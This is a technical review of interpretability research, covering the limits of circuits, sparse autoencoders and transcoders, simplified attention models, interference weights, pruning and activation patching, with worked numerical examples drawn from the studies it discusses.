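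Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot interpret the error nodes, although the nodes help show how incomplete an explanation is. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Their work on poetry illustrates what the error nodes might contain. Before Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words are often already active, and changing these features changes the line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Haiku may not plan the rhyme, or it may plan it using features that the transcoder never learned, in which case the plan would be in the error nodes.

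An error node can matter even if its contribution is small. One of the prompts in the study asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose the known features put "Austin" 3 points ahead of the next answer, and the error nodes take away 1 point. "Austin" still leads by 2 points. If an unusual wording cut the features' lead to 0.5 points, the same contribution from the error nodes would put the other answer ahead. Researchers could not predict this from the original prompt's graph, because the values in its error nodes apply only to that prompt. Researchers can tell from a large error node that something is missing, but as Muhamed and colleagues point out, they can't use it to distinguish one rare feature from another.

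Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. If the output changes as predicted, the features probably do play the role shown in the graph, but the model may still be able to produce the behavior without them. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behavior suppressed through SAE features could return mainly through the reconstruction error.

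## Do circuits and simplified models that fit on average hold on unusual inputs?

Circuits and simplified models that match a network closely on most inputs often give different answers on others, including some that look ordinary. One reason is that they leave out components the network uses on those inputs. But the size of the mismatch also depends on what researchers put in place of the missing components, so the test itself can cause some failures.

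### How researchers test a circuit

A standard task in this research is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model should complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a snack to" with "Anna". In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. Some of the circuit's attention heads detect the name that appears twice, some suppress that name, and others copy the other name to the output.

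Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it:

1. Run the full network on a prompt and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it on a replacement prompt and store the signal that each component sends.
3. Run it on the first prompt again. Leave the circuit's connections alone, but make every other connection carry the stored signal from the replacement prompt.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the original ones.

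The usual comparison is the KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

Here P(t) is the full network's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the circuit's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the network gives "Anna" 90 percent and "the" 10 percent. If the circuit gives each 50 percent, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If it gives "Anna" 0.1 percent and "the" 99.9 percent, the divergence is 5.9 nats.

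A good circuit should have three properties:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should behave like the full network.
- Completeness: it should include everything that matters for the task. In the original test, Wang and colleagues removed the same components from the circuit and the network and checked that the two still matched. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, follow other recent work and remove the whole circuit from the network to see how badly the network then does.
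- Minimality: it should be no bigger than necessary. A common measure is the share of the network's connections that it keeps.

### Three circuits and their worst cases

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts and replacement prompts each, to see what average scores hide. The first is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. The second, in the same model, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next.

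The main test paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacements, so a replacement could differ from the prompt in its names, place and object. A matched test was closer to how the circuits' discoverers had tested them. In the matched version of IOI, for example, the replacement changes only the names.

| Circuit | Replacement | Mean KL (nats) | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
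| IOI | Unrelated | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Unrelated | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Unrelated | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With unrelated replacements, the IOI circuit doesn't fit even on average, so the matched test is the better example of a circuit that fits well on average but fails badly on some inputs. Half of the matched IOI pairs have a divergence below 0.42 nats, but the worst is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the full network correctly names the recipient, while the circuit repeats the giver's name. These prompts don't look unusual. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital and Steven gives someone a kiss.

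The kiss may matter, because the IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts with romantic objects. When the researchers grouped all the unrelated pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" had some of the highest divergences in the upper percentiles, although the circuit also did poorly on some other objects and combinations of object and place. Six of the ten worst unrelated pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four, including the worst, involve a basketball.

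The matched pairs are better evidence for the pattern. Eight of the ten worst involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are only three of the eight objects in the dataset.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active when a prompt mentions something romantic. This is a guess, because they showed which prompts the circuit gets wrong but didn't identify the components responsible or measure whether those components were more active on romantic prompts. In the matched test, the replacement prompt contains the same kiss, so a component that responds to kisses would still be active. The circuit loses only the outside components' information about the names. If dormant components explain the failures, they must therefore help identify the recipient when the gift is romantic.

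The greater-than circuit held up much better. Its most likely answer matched the network's in all ten of the worst unrelated pairs. In the ten worst matched pairs, its most likely answer sometimes differed from the network's but was always a valid later year. The divergence is large in the worst unrelated pairs because they combine a late year such as 1694, which allows only five answers, with a replacement year ending in 01, which allows 98. If the network spread its probability evenly over the five answers and the circuit spread its probability evenly over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98 ÷ 5), or about 3 nats.

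### Failures that the test may create

The researchers defend unrelated replacements by pointing out that the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't involve places or objects. If that explanation is right, changing them shouldn't affect which name the model chooses. This is a reasonable test of the explanation, but KL divergence covers every possible next token. The object could affect the probability of "her" or "the" without helping the model choose between the two names, and the circuit would still get a worse score.

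Replacement prompts also add information. In seven of the ten worst unrelated pairs for the docstring circuit, the replacement was the same Python function, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit answered "file" all seven times, although the word wasn't in the original prompt. So the connections outside the circuit can carry parameter names strongly enough to decide the answer. In normal use, they would carry names from the actual prompt, which might agree with the circuit. The test shows that the circuit is incomplete, but not that the network has a hidden failure.

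Something similar may have happened with IOI. In all ten of the worst unrelated pairs, the correct answer is a name usually given to women, and every name in the replacement is usually given to men. The components outside the circuit might therefore have been supplying the wrong gender. The matched list doesn't share this pattern, but in four of its ten pairs the replacement contains one of the names in the original prompt, which could also interfere with the circuit.

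Some of the largest divergences are hard to believe. In two of the ten worst unrelated IOI pairs, the circuit's most likely answer is the correct name, but the reported divergence is above 13 nats. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's most likely token has a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. If the full network is nearly certain of the same token, the divergence can't be much above 11 nats. The listed answers and divergences must therefore come from slightly different calculations. The matched IOI list doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to give it more weight.

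### Backup heads and self-repair

A circuit can also be incomplete because the network has substitutes for the parts it uses. When researchers ablate an important attention head, other heads increase their contribution and make up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in the IOI circuit, and McGrath and colleagues later described a similar "Hydra effect".

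Suppose a main head adds 3 points to the score for "Anna", and a backup head adds nothing while the main head is working. If the main head is ablated, the backup adds 2.5 points, so the score falls by only 0.5. Ablating the backup alone has no effect, while ablating both heads lowers the score by 3 points. A researcher who tests one head at a time will underestimate the main head and miss the backup.

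A component's substitutes can already be active before it is removed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that when Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several parallel pathways write the answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text. If any one of these pathways is enough to produce the answer, removing one has little effect.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

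Chen and colleagues analyze this problem by treating connections as inputs to logic gates. Suppose components A and B both send signals to a third component. In the table below, a 1 in column A or B means that component sends its signal from the original prompt, and a 0 means it sends its signal from the replacement. The last three columns give the third component's output for each kind of gate.

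| A | B | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, which starts with both inputs at 1 and switches one at a time to 0. This changes the output of an AND gate from 1 to 0 and of an ADDER from 2 to 1, but the output of an OR gate stays at 1. Denoising starts with both inputs at 0 and restores one at a time to 1. This changes the outputs of the OR gate and the ADDER from 0 to 1, but the output of the AND gate stays at 0.

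ACDC, an automatic method that deletes connections one by one, uses noising. Suppose an OR gate has two inputs, A and B, that are both 1. If ACDC tests A first, the output doesn't change, so it deletes A. Removing B would then change the output from 1 to 0, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Faster methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect separately can miss both.

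A circuit that includes only one of the two components feeding an OR gate can have perfect faithfulness on ordinary inputs and still fail on rare ones. For example, suppose component A recognizes common names, component B recognizes all names, and the network needs only one of them to detect a name. A circuit that contains only A works as well as the full network on common names but fails on rare names, which only B recognizes.

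Chen and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising. They treat a connection found only by noising as part of an AND gate, one found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and one found by both as part of an ADDER. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, they removed one or two connections to the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. Removing one from an AND gate had about as much effect as removing two, and in ADDERs the second removal added substantially to the effect.

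The connections in an OR gate almost always came from heads that do the same job in the published IOI circuit, as expected if those heads were backups for each other. The connections in AND gates typically came from heads with different jobs.

The combined method also found more complete circuits. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on IOI and two other tasks. Removing the combined method's circuit did more damage than removing the one found by noising alone. But the two circuits were about equally faithful, so a standard faithfulness score would not have revealed the missing substitutes.

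The gates are a simplification. Real signals aren't just present or absent, and a component that responds only when exactly one of its inputs is present fits none of the three types. The classification also depends on how many connections each method keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, it will include some ADDER connections that denoising leaves out, and the combined method will misclassify them as AND gates. The researchers therefore keep the two circuits at about the same size.

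### Do rare words need a different circuit?

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a question similar to the rare-names example. In their copying task, a model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should answer with the target. They made five versions of the task, four with words from different frequency bands and one mixed. They ran ACDC three times on each version in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

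Circuits found with common words may miss something the network needs for rarer ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands of words scored only 71.7 percent on the two rarer bands, while circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1 percent on the more common ones. The full model scored at least 92.9 percent on every band.

Further tests suggest that the circuits don't contain separate mechanisms for rare and common words:

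- Circuits for rarer words were slightly larger. In Pythia-1.4B, those from the rarest of the four bands kept 3.2 percent of the model's connections, compared with 2.5 percent for the commonest, which could explain why they did better on other words.
- The researchers took the connections found in only one version and added them to a core shared by all five. These connections helped the other versions 81 to 97 percent as much as their own.
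- In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five versions were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.
- Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three runs, but the resulting circuits performed about equally well.

So ACDC seems to have kept different subsets of interchangeable connections. This fits the OR-gate analysis, in which the substitute ACDC keeps depends on the order of testing. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, the difference between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models.

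To check that their negative result wasn't due to an insensitive method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task with two rules and used ablations to confirm that each rule relied on different components. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms. But the frequency-band test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it would miss a mechanism that the network needed on one input in a thousand.

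### Scores that hide missing connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues, note that an aggregate faithfulness score can hide failures on individual inputs. They looked for this in their own circuits by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. In the four larger models, pairs agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. Pairs from different word-frequency bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, so the averages weren't hiding a systematic difference between rare and common words. But pairs still disagreed on 7 to 22 percent of examples, so two circuits with similar average accuracy can make different mistakes.

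The researchers found that a circuit can score well even when it is missing connections. Many studies keep a component's whole output if the circuit includes any connection from that component, which lets signals travel along connections that the circuit is supposed to leave out. In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five versions scored about 12 percent when the researchers kept only its own connections, and about 97 percent when they kept everything its components sent.

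### Simplified models of attention

Researchers can also simplify a network's vectors instead of removing connections. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch, simplified one part of each, and compared the simplified models' predictions with the originals' on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

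They simplified attention, which works by matching vectors called queries and keys. Each token has a query, each token before it has a key, and the token takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match its query best. Two of the simplifications were:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the queries and keys are largest overall. The simplified model keeps only the first few directions.
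- Clustering groups similar vectors together and replaces each one with the center of its group.

In both cases, they fitted the simplification using 1,000 sequences from the training data.

The first task was to predict closing brackets in sequences like "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The original two-layer model was perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, almost perfect on new ones and about 75 percent accurate on deeper nesting. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD version made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but differed from it considerably on new ones. A version with eight dimensions got some brackets wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

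The likely reason is that the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer details. To close a bracket at depth 3, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket at that depth. If the vectors only distinguish odd depths from even ones, the model might choose a bracket at depth 1 or 5 instead. The most recent odd-depth bracket may usually be the right one in a simple sequence, but it often won't be in a more complicated one.

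In a third simplification, Friedman and colleagues replaced the attention pattern with one in which each token attends only to its best match. This version closely matched the original model except on deeper nesting, where, unlike the first two, it was slightly more accurate than the original. The original sometimes attended most to the correct bracket, but its weaker attention to the others led it to a wrong answer. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would miss these failures, as with ScopeSAE's reconstructions. For safety work, missing a model's failures could be more dangerous than underestimating its accuracy.

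They found similar problems in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time with SVD and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, looking only at cases where the original model was correct. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the gap was largest for closing brackets and repeated words. Simplifying one head, which appears to be one of those that continue repeated text, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and as little as 61 percent in the other languages.

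The gap wasn't noticeable on Java functions with deeper nesting than the models had seen in training. In code that people write, nearby text may give enough clues about which bracket comes next that precise attention matters less.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failures of SVD and clustering. The training sequences may not vary enough along the directions that matter for new structures. If so, fitting the simplification on more varied data could help. Alternatively, the network may represent some important features weakly, so that SVD drops them even when the data includes them. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two. They also simplified only one part of a small model at a time, so the gap could be larger when researchers simplify a whole circuit.

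### SAEs on unfamiliar text

SAEs could have the same problem, because they learn their directions from a particular collection of text. On different text, the activations may be largest along directions that the SAE represents poorly. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch. They find the r directions that account for most of a layer's activity on the new text, and compare them with the r main directions of the SAE's decoder:

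gap = √(2 × sum of sin²θᵢ)

The angles θᵢ measure how far apart the two sets of directions are. The gap is zero when the two sets span the same space, and √(2r) when they are completely perpendicular. If all the activity on the new text lies along one direction and the decoder's only direction is 30 degrees away, the gap is about 0.71. Keeping only the part of each activation along the decoder's direction would lose sin²(30°), or 25 percent, of the activation's squared length.

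More generally, they prove that

(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) ÷ 2 × gap² ≤ extra loss ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d) ÷ 2 × gap²

The extra loss is the squared error added by using the decoder's r directions instead of the best r directions for the new text. The λ values measure the layer's activity along each of its d main directions, from largest to smallest. In the one-direction example, λ₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, so both limits equal 0.25.

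With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.3. A transcoder is like an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input. For a transcoder on GPT-2 Small, the gap was 5.9 on text like its training data, 6.2 on newer web text, 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on prompts designed to cause hallucinations. For an SAE on the same model, the gap was already 9.8 on text like its training data and rose only to about 11 on the filings and hallucination prompts. Unfamiliar text therefore explains much less of the mismatch in the SAE than in the transcoder.

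The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer reduces the gap in two steps. It first rotates the decoder's directions toward those most active on the new text, and then can adjust them to reconstruct the new activations better. The encoder stays the same, so the same features are active as before. The method needs about 2,000 activations from the new text and takes less than three seconds for GPT-2 Small or Pythia-1.4B.

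To test whether the features matter to the model, Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important ones and measured how much the score of the model's answer fell, adjusted for how much the whole reconstruction contributes. A larger fall means the features account for more of what the model uses. For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, the adjusted fall rose from 0.74 to 0.96. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose much less, from 0.789 to 0.794.

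Closing the gap isn't enough, because the measure can still fall. For the GPT-2 transcoder, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.6 to zero but lowered the measure from 0.74 to 0.44. Adjusting the directions without rotating them first left a gap of 5.9 but raised the measure to 0.85. As in the ReSAE experiments, capturing more of the activity didn't guarantee a better account of the model's behavior.

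The hallucination prompts also differ from adversarial inputs that someone has optimized against a particular model. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the method discards any information outside the decoder's r main directions before adapting to the new text. For the GPT-2 transcoder on financial filings, they used only four of the layer's 768 dimensions for this step. If a rare failure depended on a weak direction that the decoder represented only outside those four, the rotation would discard it.

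## Are small weights and normally inactive pathways unimportant?

Many small weights and inactive pathways have almost no effect on a network's output for ordinary inputs, so researchers can often remove them with little loss in performance. However, a weight's size doesn't reliably indicate its importance, and removing the smallest weights reduces performance on some tasks and examples much more than on others. Inactive pathways are harder to assess. Researchers can use some of them to change a network's output by editing its internal state, but it is still unknown whether any input can do the same.

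### Virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, examines a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The parts of the model pass information through a shared list of 256 numbers. Each input token adds to these numbers, and the model uses them to compute a score for each possible output token. Multiplying the weights that write to the list by the weights that read from it gives a "virtual weight" for each pair of source and target. For example, if the token "IN" adds 1 and 2 to two of the numbers, and the score for "E" multiplies those numbers by 0.5 and 1, the virtual weight from "IN" to "E" is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5.

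After replacing the neurons with transcoder features, the researchers had 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The virtual weights share those parameters, so training can't set each one independently. If training changes what "IN" writes to favor "E", it also changes the weights from "IN" to thousands of other tokens. Some virtual weights are side effects of this sharing. The researchers call them interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

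To find them, the researchers measured each weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the predictions) and helpfulness (how much it lowers the loss). For a weight w that leads directly to an output token,

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p(1 − p)

Here s is the source's activity (1 if the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise), and p is the probability the model gives the target token. The formula estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight.

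One of the training texts contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token favors "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. Some invented numbers show why this does little damage. Suppose the weight to "utions" is 3 and the weight to "E" is 1. Other parts of the model leave "utions" with a probability of 0.001 percent and "E" with 20 percent. Each time "IN" appears, the effectiveness is:

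- ½ × 9 × 0.00001 = 0.000045 nats for "utions";
- ½ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 nats for "E".

The smaller weight is about 1,800 times as effective as the larger one. In the real model, the weight to "utions" was roughly a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

The weight to "utions" is always slightly harmful, because it raises the probability of a token that is never correct. If "E" is the next token 20 percent of the time, the weight to "E" lowers the loss by 0.86 nats when "E" comes next and raises it by 0.14 nats otherwise, an average reduction of about 0.065 nats.

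The weight to "utions" is ineffective only as long as the rest of the model counteracts it. If an unusual context raised the token's probability to 20 percent, removing the weight would cut that to about 1.2 percent. The study gives no evidence that such a context exists, but the weight's low average effectiveness doesn't rule one out.

### Size is a poor guide to importance

Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and favored Chinese characters and punctuation. But the largest weights for a feature that responds to the ends of French words favored Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.

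A third feature, which responds to line breaks in code, shows that a small weight can matter. The line-break token has a weak positive weight to the feature, but that weight is among the most effective. Attention sends the feature a similar signal on line breaks and on other whitespace. Large negative weights from other whitespace tokens usually block that signal, while the small weight from the line-break token lets it through. A researcher who looked only at large positive weights would not learn what activates the feature.

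Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found a similar overlap in artificial networks where they knew the correct connections. They could identify interference weights in their simplest network by training two copies from different random starts. The useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. But in a network with more complicated connections, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

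### What the model loses when most weights go

In the one-layer model, removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the same number of weights by size, smallest first, raised the loss much more. This is good evidence that most of the connections are dispensable on ordinary text.

The researchers averaged each weight's effectiveness over 537 million tokens, and every weight in the removed 70 percent scored below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. Each removed weight's total over the whole sample was therefore less than 0.07 nats. Effectiveness is never negative, so by this estimate no removed weight had a large effect on even one of those tokens.

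But the researchers removed over 230 million weights together, and many small effects could add up on a particular token without showing in the average rise of 0.01 nats. In a random sample, 48 percent of weights were helpful on average, so a model that keeps only 30 percent of its weights must lose many that help slightly. The test text also came from the same collection as the training text, so the results are weak evidence about unusual or adversarial inputs.

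The effectiveness formula can also underestimate weights that suppress a token. Suppose a weight of −10 holds a token's probability down to 0.001 percent. The formula gives an effectiveness of 0.0005 nats, but removing the weight would raise the token's probability to 18 percent, a divergence of about 0.2 nats. This may be why effectiveness did not clearly outperform size for negative weights from features to output tokens, the one exception the study reports.

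Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, or at least treat them as much less important than useful ones. But they are not fully convinced, and say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

Engineers have removed weights from trained networks since at least 1990 so that the networks need fewer resources to run, a practice called pruning. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, used it to remove 30 to 40 percent of BERT's weights without affecting its original training loss or its performance on five language tasks. Removing another 30 percent lowered its score by one point on recognizing duplicate questions, but by ten points on judging whether a sentence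 is grammatical.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, argued that small weights contain knowledge that difficult tasks require. The name refers to parts of the genome that biologists once considered useless. In one experiment, they compared two versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT:

1. In "dense transfer", they fine-tuned the complete model on a new task.
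2. In "sparse transfer", they first removed the smallest weights, then fine-tuned the remaining ones on the same task.

The difference in performance between the two versions shows what the model lost when the researchers removed its small weights. To make a task harder without changing its subject, they gave both versions fewer training examples. They also tested Vicuna-7B, a chat model, without fine-tuning it, and varied the number of answer options, the number of worked examples in the prompt, or the length of the passage that contained the answer.

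In every case, pruning lowered performance more on the harder version of the task. Removing 14 percent of Vicuna's weights did not lower its score on a broad multiple-choice exam when the prompt included five worked examples, but it did when the prompt included none.

Yin and colleagues divided each drop in score by the full model's score, which may explain part of one result. If pruning reduces a model to guessing, its accuracy might fall from 70 to 50 percent on a task with two answer options, a relative drop of 29 percent. On a harder version with four options, it might fall from 50 to 25 percent, a relative drop of 50 percent. The harder version would appear more fragile even though the model had lost all ability to do the task in both cases. This problem doesn't affect the experiments that varied the worked examples or the training data.

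They also tested whether fine-tuning could replace what pruning had removed. Training the deleted weights again from zero still gave worse results than keeping their original values, even when those values stayed frozen during fine-tuning. The original small weights therefore contained useful information that the model did not relearn from the new task.

This seems to conflict with the finding that BERT can lose a third of its weights without performing worse. The likely explanation is that Gordon and colleagues removed weights gradually and then continued BERT's original training for 90,000 steps, which gave the remaining weights time to compensate. Yin and colleagues removed them all at once. A small weight can therefore be useful to a network and still be replaceable. Researchers who explain an existing network usually don't retrain it, so the results from sudden pruning are more relevant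 to them.

Later studies partly support the hypothesis. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy much faster in a network trained on a hard task than in one trained on an easy task. The study also tested networks that kept only the sign of each weight, so that every connection had equal strength. Removing the connections that had originally been weakest then improved accuracy, while removing the strongest or a random selection did not. Small weights can therefore be useful at their original size but harmful when amplified.

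*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that networks have less redundancy for retrieving knowledge than for reasoning. Larger models kept their scores on reasoning tasks until pruning had removed 50 to 60 percent, but question answering collapsed in almost every model after 40 to 50 percent. This difference in redundancy, rather than task difficulty, could explain some of the results from Yin and colleagues, whose hardest question-answering test gave the model no passage to consult.

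Other kinds of pruning also seem to affect details first. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, removed larger structures from language models that control household devices, then fine-tuned what was left. The models lost the specific details of a request before its general intent. For example, a model might still recognize a request to dim a light but choose the wrong light. For most of the models, performance fell sharply after only a little pruning. The exceptions were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components on each token.

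### Which examples change

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for individual images that pruning affects. They trained 30 image classifiers on ImageNet at each of several pruning levels, removing the smallest weights during training. For each image, they compared the most common label from the pruned networks with the most common label from 30 unpruned ones.

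| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

At the highest level, accuracy fell by only four points, but the most common label changed for about one image in ten. Some classes lost much more accuracy than others.

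The evidence that lighter pruning affects particular classes is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each of the 1,000 classes at the 5 percent significance level, so about 50 would seem affected by chance. They also found 2,019 changed labels after storing the weights at half the usual precision, which left accuracy almost the same. About 2,000 changes may therefore be normal when comparing two groups of 30 networks. Only the figures for 70 and 90 percent pruning are clearly higher.

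The affected images were difficult even before pruning. The unpruned networks classified only 40 percent of them correctly, compared with 77 percent of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the others required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or have a wrong or inadequate label. Many of the predictions therefore probably changed because the top classes already had nearly equal scores, rather than because pruning removed a separate function that the network needed for those images.

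Hooker and colleagues also found that heavy pruning made networks more sensitive to corrupted images and to natural photographs known to mislead classifiers. They concluded that pruning especially harms performance on less common kinds of examples.

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the test on text, using BERT and an older type of language model in 9,840 training runs. They confirmed that average accuracy hides pruning's effect on a subset of examples. The affected examples had longer and more complex text, but they came from common and rare classes alike, so class rarity did not explain their vulnerability in this study.

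Tropeano and colleagues compared removing the smallest weights with removing weights at random. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing the smallest half of BERT's weights and fine-tuning the rest changed 6 percent of the majority predictions, while removing a random half changed 11 percent. Small weights therefore mattered less than typical ones, but they still mattered. The researchers also stress that accuracy fell much further on the affected examples than on the whole dataset, but this is partly true by definition, because they selected the examples on which predictions had changed.

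### Waking an inactive pathway

A pathway with large weights can also be inactive, if no ordinary input changes the signal it carries. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how activation patching can make such a pathway look important. Their simplest example has three neurons and returns its input unchanged:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

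The first neuron is "disconnected", because no value it takes can affect the output. The second is "dormant", meaning that it is zero for every input but would change the output if its value changed. The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, then copies part of the second state, (5, 0, 5), into the first, (1, 0, 1):

- Copying the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5.
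- Copying either of the other neurons alone leaves the output at 1.
- Copying along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2, also changes the output to 5. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it gives (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The last result suggests that the first two neurons jointly store the input and pass it on, but they never do this when the network runs normally. The patch takes a difference in the disconnected neuron and moves half of it into the dormant one.

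Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, where the model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to a layer of neurons that contributes little to the published circuit. Copying along the learned direction reduced the correct name's lead by 47 percent, but copying the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. The layer's 3,072 neurons produce only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.

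They suggest that the same mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. The edit may create its own route to the output through a dormant pathway.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They use the three-neuron network to argue that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. The network's output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so a change along (0, −1, 2) has no effect. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), therefore has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. By this calculation, the neuron that carries the input keeps 20 percent of its effect and looks like an illusion.

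That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the standard definition of patching requires, makes the output 5. The misleading direction gives 40 percent without rescaling and 100 percent with it. So in this network the test either scores the wrong direction higher or can't distinguish the two. This supports the doubts about the example, but it doesn't show that the test fails in GPT-2, where the layer outputs 768 numbers instead of one.

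Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to show that DAS had found anything, because the patch made the model prefer the other name in only 4 percent of cases. On a typical prompt, the model initially favors the correct name by about 33 to 1. The patch cuts the logit difference between the two names by 47 percent, which still leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size matters because circuits often combine several contributions, and three like this one would change the answer.

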